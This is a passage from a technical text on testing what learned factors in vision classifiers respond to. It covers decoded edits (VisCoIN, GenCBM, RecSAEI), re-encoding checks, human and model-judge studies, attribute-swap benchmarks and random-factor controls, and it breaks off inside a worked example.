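Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe the standard procedure, a latent traversal:

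1. Encode a seed image and record its latents.
2. Vary one latent from −3 to 3 and hold the others at their recorded values.
3. Decode each version and compare the images.

One experiment used images of a blob on a black background, where only the blob's horizontal and vertical position varied. A β-VAE with β = 150 encoded the position in two latents, and small steps along either one moved the blob smoothly. An ordinary VAE spread the same information over four latents. Most small steps still moved the blob slightly, but some made it jump. Near these jumps the decoder produced poor images, including some with two blobs. The second blob is an artefact, but a viewer might mistake it for part of the latent's meaning.

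Limiting the information also reduces detail. Burgess and colleagues trained a model to draw small white shapes while gradually raising the amount of information available to it. At 3.1 nats (a unit of information), the reconstructions showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. The model used its capacity first for whatever reduced the pixel error most. A bird's eye colour affects few pixels, so a decoder trained this way may never draw it correctly, and a traversal of an eye-colour latent would then show no change.

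If latents are correlated, changing one while holding the others fixed can also give the decoder a combination of values that rarely or never occurred in training. Locatello and colleagues found that the average latent values people use as the representation were correlated for most of the methods they tested. The correlations were usually higher with stronger penalties.

A VAE can produce a latent traversal with its own decoder, which takes the latents as input. Most concept-based classifiers have no decoder, so they need an additional method for producing an image from the factors.

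### VisCoIN's translator

VisCoIN connects its factors to StyleGAN2-ADA, a generator that turns latent vectors into realistic images. Parekh and colleagues freeze an ordinary pretrained classifier and the pretrained generator, then train three smaller parts together. The first computes the factors from the classifier's hidden layers, with 256 factors for CUB. The second is a linear head that predicts the class from the factors, and the third is a translator that converts the factors into latent vectors for the generator.

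The training loss adds up these terms:

| Term | Weight on CUB | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy between the head's prediction and the original classifier's | 0.5 | Reproduce the original predictions |
| Squared and absolute pixel differences between photograph and reconstruction | 1 each | Match the pixels |
| LPIPS, a difference measured in a vision network's features | 3 | Make the reconstruction look like the photograph |
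| Cross-entropy between the original classifier's predictions on the reconstruction and on the photograph | 0.1 | Keep the evidence for the class |
| Sum of the activations | 0.2 | Keep the factors sparse |
| Overlap between the factors' weight vectors | 1 | Make factors rely on different features |
| Squared distance from the generator's average latent vector | 1 | Stay where the generator works well |

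To visualise a factor, one multiplies its activation by λ, leaves the other factors unchanged, and decodes the result. A λ of 0 removes the factor and a λ of 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction. The edited image should be compared with that reconstruction, because differences from the original photograph also include reconstruction error. In one example from CUB, raising λ from 1 to 4 enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird.

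Parekh and colleagues found that the changes were consistent up to a λ of about 3 or 4. Much larger values push the latent vectors far from the average, where the generator is less reliable. Multiplication also has no effect on a factor whose activation is zero, so the method works only on photographs where the factor is active.

Subtracting the original picture from the edited one can show where the edit changed the image. An edit that makes feathers blacker lowers the pixel values, so it may not appear in a difference image that displays only increases. Displaying the absolute difference at each pixel avoids this problem.

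For 256 × 256 images, StyleGAN uses 14 latent vectors, ordered from coarse layout to fine detail. The factors set only the middle nine. The first three and the last two come from an extra "support" representation, which improves the reconstruction but does not enter the linear head. Editing a factor leaves these five vectors unchanged, so if the factor responds to the bird's pose or to very fine texture, the edited image may not show this.

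### What VisCoIN's scores measure

Parekh and colleagues introduced a consistency score to check whether editing a factor has a similar effect on different images. For each factor, they take 100 images that strongly activate it and decode two versions of each, one with the factor at zero and one with it at twice its highest activation in the set. They then train a linear classifier to distinguish the two versions using the original network's internal features. The score is the classifier's accuracy on edits of new images, where guessing would give 50%.

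Computing the faithfulness score involves zeroing every factor whose normalised contribution exceeds a threshold, decoding the result into an image, and running that image back through the model. The score is the median drop in the predicted class's probability compared with the unedited reconstruction.

| Result on CUB | VisCoIN | FLINT |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, edits to 2 times the maximum | 85.0% | 72.6% |
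| Consistency, edits to 3 times the maximum | 93.4% | 76.4% |
| Faithfulness, threshold 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.004 |
| Faithfulness, threshold 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on unedited reconstructions | 58% | 4.5% |

The consistency result shows that VisCoIN's edits are more recognisable than FLINT's, but not that each edit changes a single attribute, because an edit that always changes the same two attributes can also get a perfect score. With a different generator, ProgressiveGAN, consistency on a dataset of faces rose from 85.5% to 93.8%, yet an example factor from that model changed both the smile and the length of the hair.

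In a second consistency test, Parekh and colleagues trained a network to recognise CUB's 312 attributes and measured how often raising a factor increased the probability of one particular attribute by more than 0.1. For the attribute that each factor affected most often, this happened in an average of 64.4% of images for VisCoIN and 39.6% for FLINT. This test has a similar gap, since it does not penalise a factor for also changing other attributes.

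The faithfulness comparison is less informative than it looks. FLINT's model correctly classifies only 4.5% of its own reconstructions, so the probability of the correct class is usually too low to fall much further. VisCoIN's score also depends heavily on the loss term that preserves the evidence for the class. At a threshold of 0.2, the score was 0.001 without that term and 0.236 with double its usual weight, but the higher weight made the reconstructions look less like the photographs. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a high weight may make the system add spurious features that the classifier treats as evidence for the class. A large drop in probability therefore doesn't establish that the change a person notices caused it.

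In the last row of the table, VisCoIN classifies 79.4% of the original photographs correctly but only 58% of the reconstructions. Reconstruction therefore loses some of the detail the classifier uses, even before anyone edits a factor.

### GenCBM's vote over several edits

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the need for a translator by computing the concepts from a generator's own latent vectors. Their model, GenCBM, uses named medical concepts, but the editing procedure would also work for a learned factor with a direction in the same latent space. It has five steps:

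1. Train a StyleGAN generator, and an encoder that converts each image into 14 latent vectors from which the generator can rebuild it.
2. Predict the concepts from these vectors with linear layers.
3. Move the vectors along a concept's direction by several different distances, and decode each result.
4. Compare each edited image with the unedited reconstruction, blur the difference map, and keep the top 5% of pixels, ignoring differences below 5 on a scale of 0 to 255.
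5. Mark the pixels that appear in at least five of the resulting masks.

Voting across edit sizes is a compromise between edits too small to see and edits so large that they alter correlated features. The vote should remove regions that change at only one or two sizes, but it will also keep a second feature if the generator changes that feature at every size.

Fang and colleagues found that GenCBM predicted concepts with an average F1 score of 63% on skin images, matching the best competitor, and 39% on chest X-rays, the same as an ordinary CBM. They also describe its localization as the most accurate of the methods they compared, but they support this only with example pictures. They report no overlap score, although their skin dataset includes annotated regions. An overlap score would also be useful because the fixed cutoff limits each mask to at most about 5% of the image, whether the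 finding is a small spot or an enlarged heart.

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, did measure localization for a related method. They trained a linear classifier on the latents of a simple autoencoder to separate chest X-rays with and without a finding. They then moved each image's latents along the resulting direction, decoded them, and compared the changed area with annotated boxes. The table compares the intersection over union for directions from one dataset with that of latent shift, an earlier method that follows a classifier's gradient through an autoencoder.

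| Finding | Concept direction | Latent shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

The method worked moderately well for enlarged hearts and failed for nodules. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder reconstructs small features poorly, and that small findings vary in location, while the heart is always in roughly the same place. The heart's consistent position also makes the result for enlarged hearts less convincing, since a map that always highlighted the heart would do fairly well. Although these are directions in the autoencoder's latent space and not a classifier's factors, a decoder that cannot draw a nodule cannot show a nodule factor either. GenCBM's generator may draw small findings better, but example pictures are not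 enough to establish that.

### RecSAEI's edits to patches

*From Activation to Intervention* introduced RecSAEI, a method that applies decoded edits to sparse autoencoder factors in a vision transformer. It uses a separately trained decoder to rebuild an image from the transformer's patch representations.

Let h be the vector for one patch, z the factor's activation there, and w the factor's direction in the autoencoder's decoder. To multiply the activation by γ, RecSAEI replaces h with

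h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 0 removes the factor, 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and 4 amplifies the factor. The edit covers only the most active patches, with enough of them to include 80% of the factor's total activation and a minimum of four. The edited patches then pass through the transformer's last layer and into the image decoder.

RecSAEI adds the change in the factor directly to h. It would be simpler to change z and use the autoencoder's reconstruction of the patch, but the reconstruction's errors would then appear in the picture along with the edit. Suppose h = (5, 2), the autoencoder reconstructs it as (4.6, 2.3), and the factor has z = 2 and w = (1, 0). Doubling the activation should add (2, 0) to h, and RecSAEI does this, giving (7, 2). The simpler method gives (6.6, 2.3), a change of (1.6, 0.3). Even at γ = 1, which should leave the patch unchanged, the simpler method would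 change it by (−0.4, 0.3).

The image decoder does not use the class token, which summarises the whole image, so RecSAEI visualises class-token factors by editing the patches instead. It computes the gradient of the class-token factor with respect to each patch. It then scores every patch factor by the absolute value of its activation times its effect on the class-token factor, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The edit moves the patches along a weighted sum of these factors' directions. In effect, this changes the parts of the image representation that the transformer uses to compute the class-token factor.

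In the published examples, a given factor has similar effects on different images. Raising one patch factor added green plants to three photographs, and raising one class-token factor made the headlights of three cars taller and brighter. Other edits are harder to interpret. The researchers broke down three class-token factors into parts, and the same patch factor scored highest for all three. That patch factor is most active on the background, and editing it alone altered almost the entire picture.

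### When one edit changes two things

Increasing one VisCoIN factor on a photograph of a face produced both squinting eyes and a beard. The factor may respond to both attributes, or it may respond to only one, with the translator or generator adding the other because the two often occur together.

A simple model shows how the second case can arise. Suppose factor 17 from the blackbird example measures only the white wing patch, which has a correlation of 0.6 with reeds in the training photographs, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If no other factor carries information about reeds, a linear decoder that minimises squared error will predict reeds as 0.6 times factor 17. Raising the factor by 1 then adds 1 unit of wing patch and 0.6 units of reeds, although reeds have no effect on the factor. If another factor measures reeds, the decoder can use it instead, and raising factor 17 adds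 no reeds.

The change visible in a decoded edit can therefore depend on which other factors the model has. A generator trained on the same photographs also adds its own correlations, like the one between cows and grass in the earlier example.

This is desirable for some purposes. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) introduced C-VCE, which puts named concepts inside an image generator so that users can switch them on and off. They list respect for correlations between features among its advantages, and respecting those correlations does help produce a plausible picture of what a different case would look like. But someone who wants to know whether factor 17 responds to reeds or to wing patches needs to break the correlation between them.

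### Re-encoding the edited image

The basic check is to run the edited picture back through the encoder and see which factors changed:

1. Decode the unedited representation, run the picture through the encoder, and record every factor. These are the reference values.
2. Do the same with the edited representation.
3. Subtract the reference values, and compare the target's change with the change requested.
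4. List the other factors that changed most, in standard deviations of each factor across the dataset, because raw activations have arbitrary scales.
5. Repeat on a few dozen photographs, with several sizes of edit in both directions.

Suppose someone doubles factor 17 from 2.0 to 4.0, and all three factors below have a standard deviation of 1:

| Factor | Photograph | Unedited reconstruction | Edited reconstruction | Change from the edit |
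|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 17 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | +1.2 |
| Factor 52 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | +1.1 |
| "Yellow head" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Reconstruction alone lowered factor 17's activation by 0.6. The requested increase was 2.0, but the edit then raised factor 17 by only 1.2 and factor 52 by nearly as much. The visible change in the image may therefore be due to factor 52. Editing factor 52 alone and checking whether factor 17 changes would help separate their effects.

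*From Activation to Intervention* reports this kind of check for RecSAEI:

| Measure after re-encoding | Patch factors | Class-token factors |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that moved the factor in the intended direction | 64.4% | 87.0% |
| Series in which larger edits never gave a smaller response | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| Rank correlation between edit size and response | 0.71 | 0.93 |

More than a third of the edits to patch factors failed to move the factor in the intended direction. An image from a failed edit is poor evidence about the factor, however clear the change looks. Some edits may have failed because they tried to lower a factor that was already inactive in the unedited reconstruction. Edits to class-token factors did better, but the two results are not directly comparable, because the class-token edits combine many patch directions chosen for their effect on the target.

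Checking the activation inside the model, before decoding, is not enough. The researchers compared RecSAEI with an edit that follows the raw gradient of the class-token factor. Both edits changed the patches by the same total amount:

| Edit | Size | Change before decoding | Change after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.01 | +180.9 | +28.7 |
| RecSAEI, 256 patch factors | 0.01 | +50.7 | +12.6 |
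| Raw gradient | 0.03 | +342.5 | −18.5 |
| RecSAEI, 256 patch factors | 0.03 | +99.8 | +33.9 |

The larger gradient edit seemed the most effective of the four inside the model, but it made the image collapse and so had the opposite of the intended effect in the picture. Even with RecSAEI, only a quarter to a third of the change remained after decoding. Larger increases in a factor also affected other factors more, which the researchers attribute to the edited representations leaving the range seen in training. The most useful edit is therefore often the smallest one with a visible and repeatable effect.

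The researchers measured side effects with a selectivity score, the target factor's absolute change divided by the average absolute change in all the other factors. When factors are sparse, this average can hide a large side effect. If the target and one other factor each change by 10, and the remaining 4,094 class-token factors do not change, the average for the others is about 0.0024 and the selectivity is 4,095. The score is high even though the picture could equally well illustrate the other factor. The list in step 4 would show the other factor's change.

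### Realistic edits that mislead

Research on counterfactual images deals with a closely related problem. A counterfactual image is a photograph edited to change a classifier's prediction. Oueslati and colleagues list three usual requirements for the edited image: it must change the prediction, stay close to the original, and look plausible. Noise too faint to see can meet the first two without revealing anything a person would recognise. Most recent methods therefore use an image generator to keep the edits realistic.

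As with optimised images, realism does not guarantee faithfulness. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a low-quality image that clearly shows which features the classifier uses is worth more than a high-quality one that doesn't. They also point out that a classifier can have local quirks even among realistic images, which an edit may exploit.

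They tested for this by training a second network to imitate the classifier from a different random start, then checking whether each successful edit also changed the second network's prediction. The table gives the results for a smile classifier trained on photographs with a copyright tag correlated with smiling. All four methods use a diffusion model as the generator.

| Method | Edits that changed the prediction | Share of these that also changed the second network's prediction |
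|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% |

DiME nearly always changed the prediction, but few of its edits carried over to the imitation. SCE, Bender and colleagues' own method, searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so this test probably suits it better than the other methods.

They also built a dataset that allows a more direct check. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and the classifier had learned to rely mainly on the background's brightness. A score of about 100 means a method's edits changed the background as often as they should have. SCE scored 104, ACE 37, FastDiME 7 and DiME 0. DiME did change some predictions, but its edits did not reveal the feature the classifier mostly used.

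Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, see a further risk in methods that add a separate image encoder, because the edits may then reflect that encoder's features instead of the classifier's. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves an image's features in a straight line across the classifier's own decision boundary and trains a generator to draw the points along the way. One of its loss terms is

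‖z − F(G(z))‖

where z is the edited feature vector, G the generator and F the classifier's encoder. This term trains the generator to pass the re-encoding check.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in that check. When Chowdhury and colleagues added a common loss term that keeps the edited image close to the original, the generator learned to produce images that looked like the original but contained invisible noise that made the classifier assign them to the target class. They replaced the term with one that keeps distances between images roughly proportional to distances between their features.

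A decoded edit of a learned factor can fail in the same way, especially if re-encoding was part of the decoder's training. One test is to add faint noise to the edited and unedited pictures, or compress them, and then re-encode them. If the difference in the factor's activation disappears, it depended on fragile detail. Another test is to train a second network to predict the factor's activation from ordinary photographs and check that the edit also changes that network's prediction, although the second network may rely on different evidence. If a person can't see any difference between the two pictures, they can't form a hypothesis from the edit, even if the re-encoded activation changed exactly as requested.

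## Testing a hypothesis about a factor on new images

People can use top images, attribution maps, optimised images and decoded edits to form a hypothesis about what a factor responds to. To test the hypothesis, someone has to use it to predict the factor's activation on images that weren't used to form it. In FaCT's user study, people instead rated how interpretable a factor seemed, and these ratings could not be proved wrong as a prediction can.

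### Choosing between two images

In the usual test, a person sees an explanation of a factor and two new images, and says which image activates the factor more; guessing is right 50% of the time. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test for the channels of Inception-V1. The explanation was a set of reference images, either optimised images or photographs. The two new images were photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range, which made the test about as easy as possible.

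| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs with the highest and lowest activations | 92% |
| Optimised images for the highest and lowest activations | 82% |
| One photograph with a high activation | 73% |
| One optimised image for a high activation | 65% |
| None | close to 50% |

People were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly. Experts in neural networks did no better than other participants. Adding images with low activations tended to help, especially when they were photographs.

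A 2021 study by Zimmermann and others also found optimised images helpful, but no more so than photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with nine networks, 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs, and less accurate with optimised images on every network tested with both. Optimised images were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far better. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret.

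Photographs have an advantage in this test because the two new images are also photographs, so a viewer can match colours and backgrounds directly. The comparison is still fair if the aim is to predict what a unit does on photographs. However, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that accuracy drops sharply when the two images differ less in activation, so a score of 80% on extreme pairs does not measure how well people understand a unit over its whole range of activations.

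### Right answers without understanding

Someone can also choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the low-activation images all show ducks on water and one of the two new images does too, the other is probably the right answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by repeating the 2023 test on two networks. They replaced the high-activation images with images from the middle of each unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People's accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, both clearly above chance.

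In the original test, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But the reversal depends on correcting by subtraction. The ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline and the transformer 46, and both achieved about 57% of their possible gain. It is safer to conclude that the original three-point difference meant very little.

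Two tests use no second image, so that participants cannot answer by elimination. In one, a person studies a feature's explanation and then clicks where the feature should be active on a new photograph. In the other, the person describes the feature in a few words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, so they are closer to the learned factors of a concept-based classifier than ordinary channels are. Each explanation included an optimised image made with MACO, nine top-activating photographs, and attribution maps from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image many times and averages the effects.

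A click's score depends on the RISE map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower map value than the clicked pixel, and p_μ the share with a lower value than the map's mean. The score is

- 0.5 × p / p_μ if the clicked pixel is below the mean;
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) if it is above.

For example, if 70% of pixels are below the mean and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 91% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.85. The table gives click scores multiplied by 100, from 377 people across both tests. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

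| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features but scored lowest on them in both clicks and agreement. Feeling sure that one understands a factor is therefore poor evidence for a hypothesis about it.

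A click score of 50, which Colin and colleagues describe as chance, is the score for clicking a pixel of average value. A click at a random position scores 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average, which is 0.40 in the example above. But someone who always clicks on the main object might do well without looking at the explanation. Colin and colleagues' own control, an explanation with uninformative images, would give a better reference point for this test too. Errors in the RISE maps also affect the score, although the broad order of the networks stayed the same when the team rescored the clicks with a different attribution method.

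Neither the clicking test nor the description test fully replaces the choice between two images. Clicking in the right place doesn't show that a person can predict whether the factor would be active on another photograph, and a description can fit the top images but still be much too broad. A sensible compromise is to keep the two-image test and run it again with uninformative explanations.

### What a language model can judge

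Testing thousands of factors with people is expensive, so some researchers use a model as the judge. *From Activation to Intervention* used GPT-5.6-Terra to compare several kinds of evidence about sparse autoencoder factors, including RecSAEI's decoded edits. Each of its benchmarks had 1,000 factors, with five pairs of photographs per factor.

The two photographs in each pair had to be more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but the weaker activation had to be less than 15% of the stronger one. This made the pairs harder than random ones, because a judge could not simply pick the photograph that looked more like the top images overall. The table shows the judge's accuracy on NABirds, a collection of North American bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

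| Evidence | NABirds, DINOv3 | NABirds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.8% | 74.1% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0% | 67.9% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Top and bottom images and edits | 74.8% | 69.2% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

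Images with low activations were the most useful addition. On NABirds with DINOv3, they raised accuracy by 6.7 points over top images alone, while edits raised it by 1.9 points. Low-activation images also take much less compute than edits because they need no image decoder.

Adding edits to both improved accuracy a little further, by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network. With 5,000 pairs, the margin of error on a single accuracy is a bit over one point, though it is smaller for a difference measured on the same pairs. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single gain. But the judge saw extra pictures whenever it saw edits, and a comparison with edits of a randomly chosen factor would show whether the content of those pictures mattered.

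On ImageNet with DINOv3, edits lowered accuracy slightly when the judge already had top and bottom images, and by 3.3 points when it had only top images. *From Activation to Intervention* suggests that ImageNet's broad categories make the answer easy to find without edits. This could explain why edits did not help, but not why they lowered accuracy. The edits may have misled the judge, since edits to patch factors often failed the re-encoding check.

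A smaller experiment, on 200 NABirds factors, compared images with written descriptions based on the same images. With top images alone, the judge scored 63.4% from the images and 62.9% from the description. With top images, bottom images and edits, it scored 72.9% from the images but only 67.1% from the description. The judge evidently used visual details that were missing from the description. Testing a stated hypothesis, such as "yellow head", therefore requires giving the judge only those words. A high score from images shows that the images are informative, but there may be no short description that captures why.

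A model judge can make more judgments than any human study could. Testing the eight combinations with five kinds of evidence required 200,000 judgments, more than the number of responses in the 2023 study of nine networks. The model can also apply the same procedure to every factor, so it is suitable for ranking kinds of evidence or finding factors whose descriptions clearly fail.

Testing a hypothesis with a model cannot show that a person would make the same predictions. The model may detect textures that people overlook, or miss a difference obvious to a birder. The only way to know is to have people answer some of the same questions, and there is little such evidence so far beyond the small comparison by Chiaburu and colleagues. It would be worth having people judge a few hundred randomly chosen pairs to see whether they and the model make mistakes on the same ones.

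No judge, human or model, can separate two properties that always occur together in the test photographs. That requires changing the images.

### Swapping one attribute

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 bird images, each with one attribute that is wrong for the species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given a prompt for such a bird, an ordinary image generator tends to draw a normal blue jay. They therefore generated two images in parallel from the same starting noise, one prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown. Where the generator's steps for the two images were similar, they averaged the steps, which pushed the first image towards a yellow crown. They reduced this averaging as the images took shape and discarded the second image at the end.

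They made 500 images for each combination of species and attribute and kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. After people checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, 768 combinations remained, covering 33 species and 32 attributes.

The benchmark tests named concepts. A concept bottleneck model trained on CUB should predict the inserted attribute and stop predicting the one it replaced. The table shows how often models predicted each attribute. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami et al.) uses the same test.

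| Tested by | Model | Reported the inserted attribute | Reported the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bader and colleagues | People | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| | CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| | CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| | CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Alshami and colleagues | CBM | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| | CEM | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| | MCBM | 32.9% | 41.1% |
| | AR-CBM | 33.9% | 49.8% |
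| | SCBM-A | 33.9% | 47.9% |
| | SCBM-G | 30.7% | 48.9% |

Both papers stress that the models detected the inserted attribute less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. That comparison is a little harsh, because a cautious model that rarely predicts any attribute would also score below 50%. Comparing the two columns avoids this problem, and every model in the table except one CEM predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one. The columns do not cover exactly the same attributes, so small differences mean little, but most of the gaps are 10 points or more. The models seem to have recognised the species and then predicted the attributes typical of it.

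The two CEMs performed very differently on the swapped attributes, and the better one agreed with only 81% of CUB's concept labels, compared with 96% for the other. This fits the earlier finding that near-perfect agreement with CUB's species-level labels requires predicting what is typical of the species instead of what is visible in the image. However, this is only one pair of models, and training ordinary CBMs on per-image labels did not improve their detection of inserted attributes.

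Some of the failures could have occurred because the images are synthetic. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species for which a separate classifier had recognised all 20 trial images from the generator. Testing the same concept models on generated birds with their normal attributes would be a further control. If the models also fail on those images, the attribute swap is not the cause.

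CLIP and similar networks also had trouble with the swaps. Given the options for one body part, they picked the inserted attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 9% for guessing. They picked the removed attribute 18% to 27% of the time. Many unlabelled factors come from the features of such networks, so a factor that appears to detect colour may partly detect species.

To test the hypothesis that a learned factor responds to a yellow crown, one can compare its activation on generated images of blue jays with yellow crowns and with blue crowns. The species is the same in both groups, so the activation of a factor that responds only to species should not change. Both groups need to be generated, because a comparison with real photographs would mix the effect of the crown with the effect of using synthetic images.

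### Removing a region, with a control

If a hypothesis names a part of the image, removing that part should lower the activation more than removing a control region does.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used this design on a classifier of aircraft photographs. The network divides each image into a 7 × 7 grid, and a sparse autoencoder computes 8,192 factors for every cell. Sharma tested eight factors, interpreted as features such as "landing gear" or "fuselage windows", and selected the 50 cells with the highest activations for each. Sharma blurred either the cell or a 3 × 3 block around it, then repeated the blur at a randomly chosen cell in the same photograph.

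| Measure | Factor's region | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in activation, one cell blurred | 0.310 | 0.033 |
| Drop in activation, 3 × 3 cells blurred | 1.578 | 0.286 |
| Predicted aircraft changed, 3 × 3 cells blurred | 22.0% | 4.5% |

The larger block lowered the activation 5.5 times as much as the random one, and its effect was greater for all eight factors. This is good evidence that the factors depend on the area around the chosen cell. It is weaker evidence for the readings, because the block covers up to 18% of the photograph. Blurring the landing gear at that scale also blurs the nearby engine and fuselage, and Sharma notes that the landing-gear factors were sometimes active on those parts.

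A random control block matches the target region's size but not its content. It may contain mostly sky, and blurring sky changes very little. When testing "landing gear", a better control is an engine of about the same size and contrast, because blurring either one removes a detailed part of the aircraft. It also helps to choose control regions that don't overlap the target and to check that the edits change the pixels by similar amounts.

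The result in the last row of the table should not be attributed to the factors. When Sharma set a factor to zero across the whole image without altering the photograph, no predictions changed. The score for the correct aircraft fell by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.503 when the block was blurred. Blurring destroys the evidence for every factor that uses the region, so its effect on the predicted class is weak evidence about any single factor. Sharma chose the eight factors by hand for their clear appearance, and less clear ones may behave differently.

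### Comparison with random factors

A hypothesis can also do well in a test because nearly any factor would give a similar result. To check for this, researchers run the same test on factors with less training or none.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale, mostly with language models. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some common but most rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered only 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that individual factors correspond to anything in the data.

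For real language models, nobody knows the correct features, so they compared trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, where random weights determine which inputs activate each factor, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

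A language model named each factor based on the text passages that activated it most, then used the name to predict which of 100 new passages activated it. For one common type of autoencoder, the average accuracy was 0.90 for trained factors and 0.88 for factors from the soft-frozen version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

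The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. More importantly, its encoder trains freely, and the encoder determines which inputs activate a factor, so good names are not surprising. The frozen encoder is the relevant comparison for what a factor responds to, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its factors scoring above 0.7.

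On the other tests, trained autoencoders were significantly better than random baselines at isolating a concept in a single factor in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at making targeted changes to the model's output in 20 of 30. Saying that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is therefore too strong here as well. But the gaps were often small, which is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as proof.

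The study's evidence from images is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP by looking at example images. Some trained factors were clearer, but many in the middle layers were as hard to interpret as the random ones. The earlier comparison with human annotations, where the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders, is better evidence that training matters for images.

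One useful control for a single factor is to replace it with random directions in the same feature space, with thresholds set so that each direction is active on as many images as the factor. Someone then collects the top images for each direction, writes a hypothesis and tests it in the same way. If random directions typically score as well as the factor, the score is no evidence that training produced an unusually clear factor, though the hypothesis about the factor could still be correct.

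The second control keeps the factor and its test images but shows people the explanation of a different factor. If they do equally well with the wrong explanation, they are getting their answers from something other than the explanation, and their score does not support the hypothesis.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the top images for a factor mostly show yellow-headed blackbirds, and someone reads the factor as "yellow head". People who know only those two words look at 100 pairs of new photographs and pick the one with the higher activation in 68 of them. The 95% interval is

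0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 100),

or about 59% to 77%. This rules out coin-tossing. However, suppose that people who see the name of an unrelated factor get 57 right on a different 100 pairs. The difference is then 11 points, with an interval from about −2 to 24, so the name may have contributed nothing. With 400 pairs in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about 4 to 18, and the result would be worth something.

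The next step is to edit the photographs. Painting the birds' yellow heads black lowers the activation by 70% on average, and painting their black bodies brown lowers it by 10%. The body is much larger than the head, so the amount of paint doesn't explain the difference. The factor depends on something about the head, but at least five other hypotheses fit these results.

| Rival hypothesis | Why it survives | Next test | Result if the rival is right |
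|---|---|---|---|
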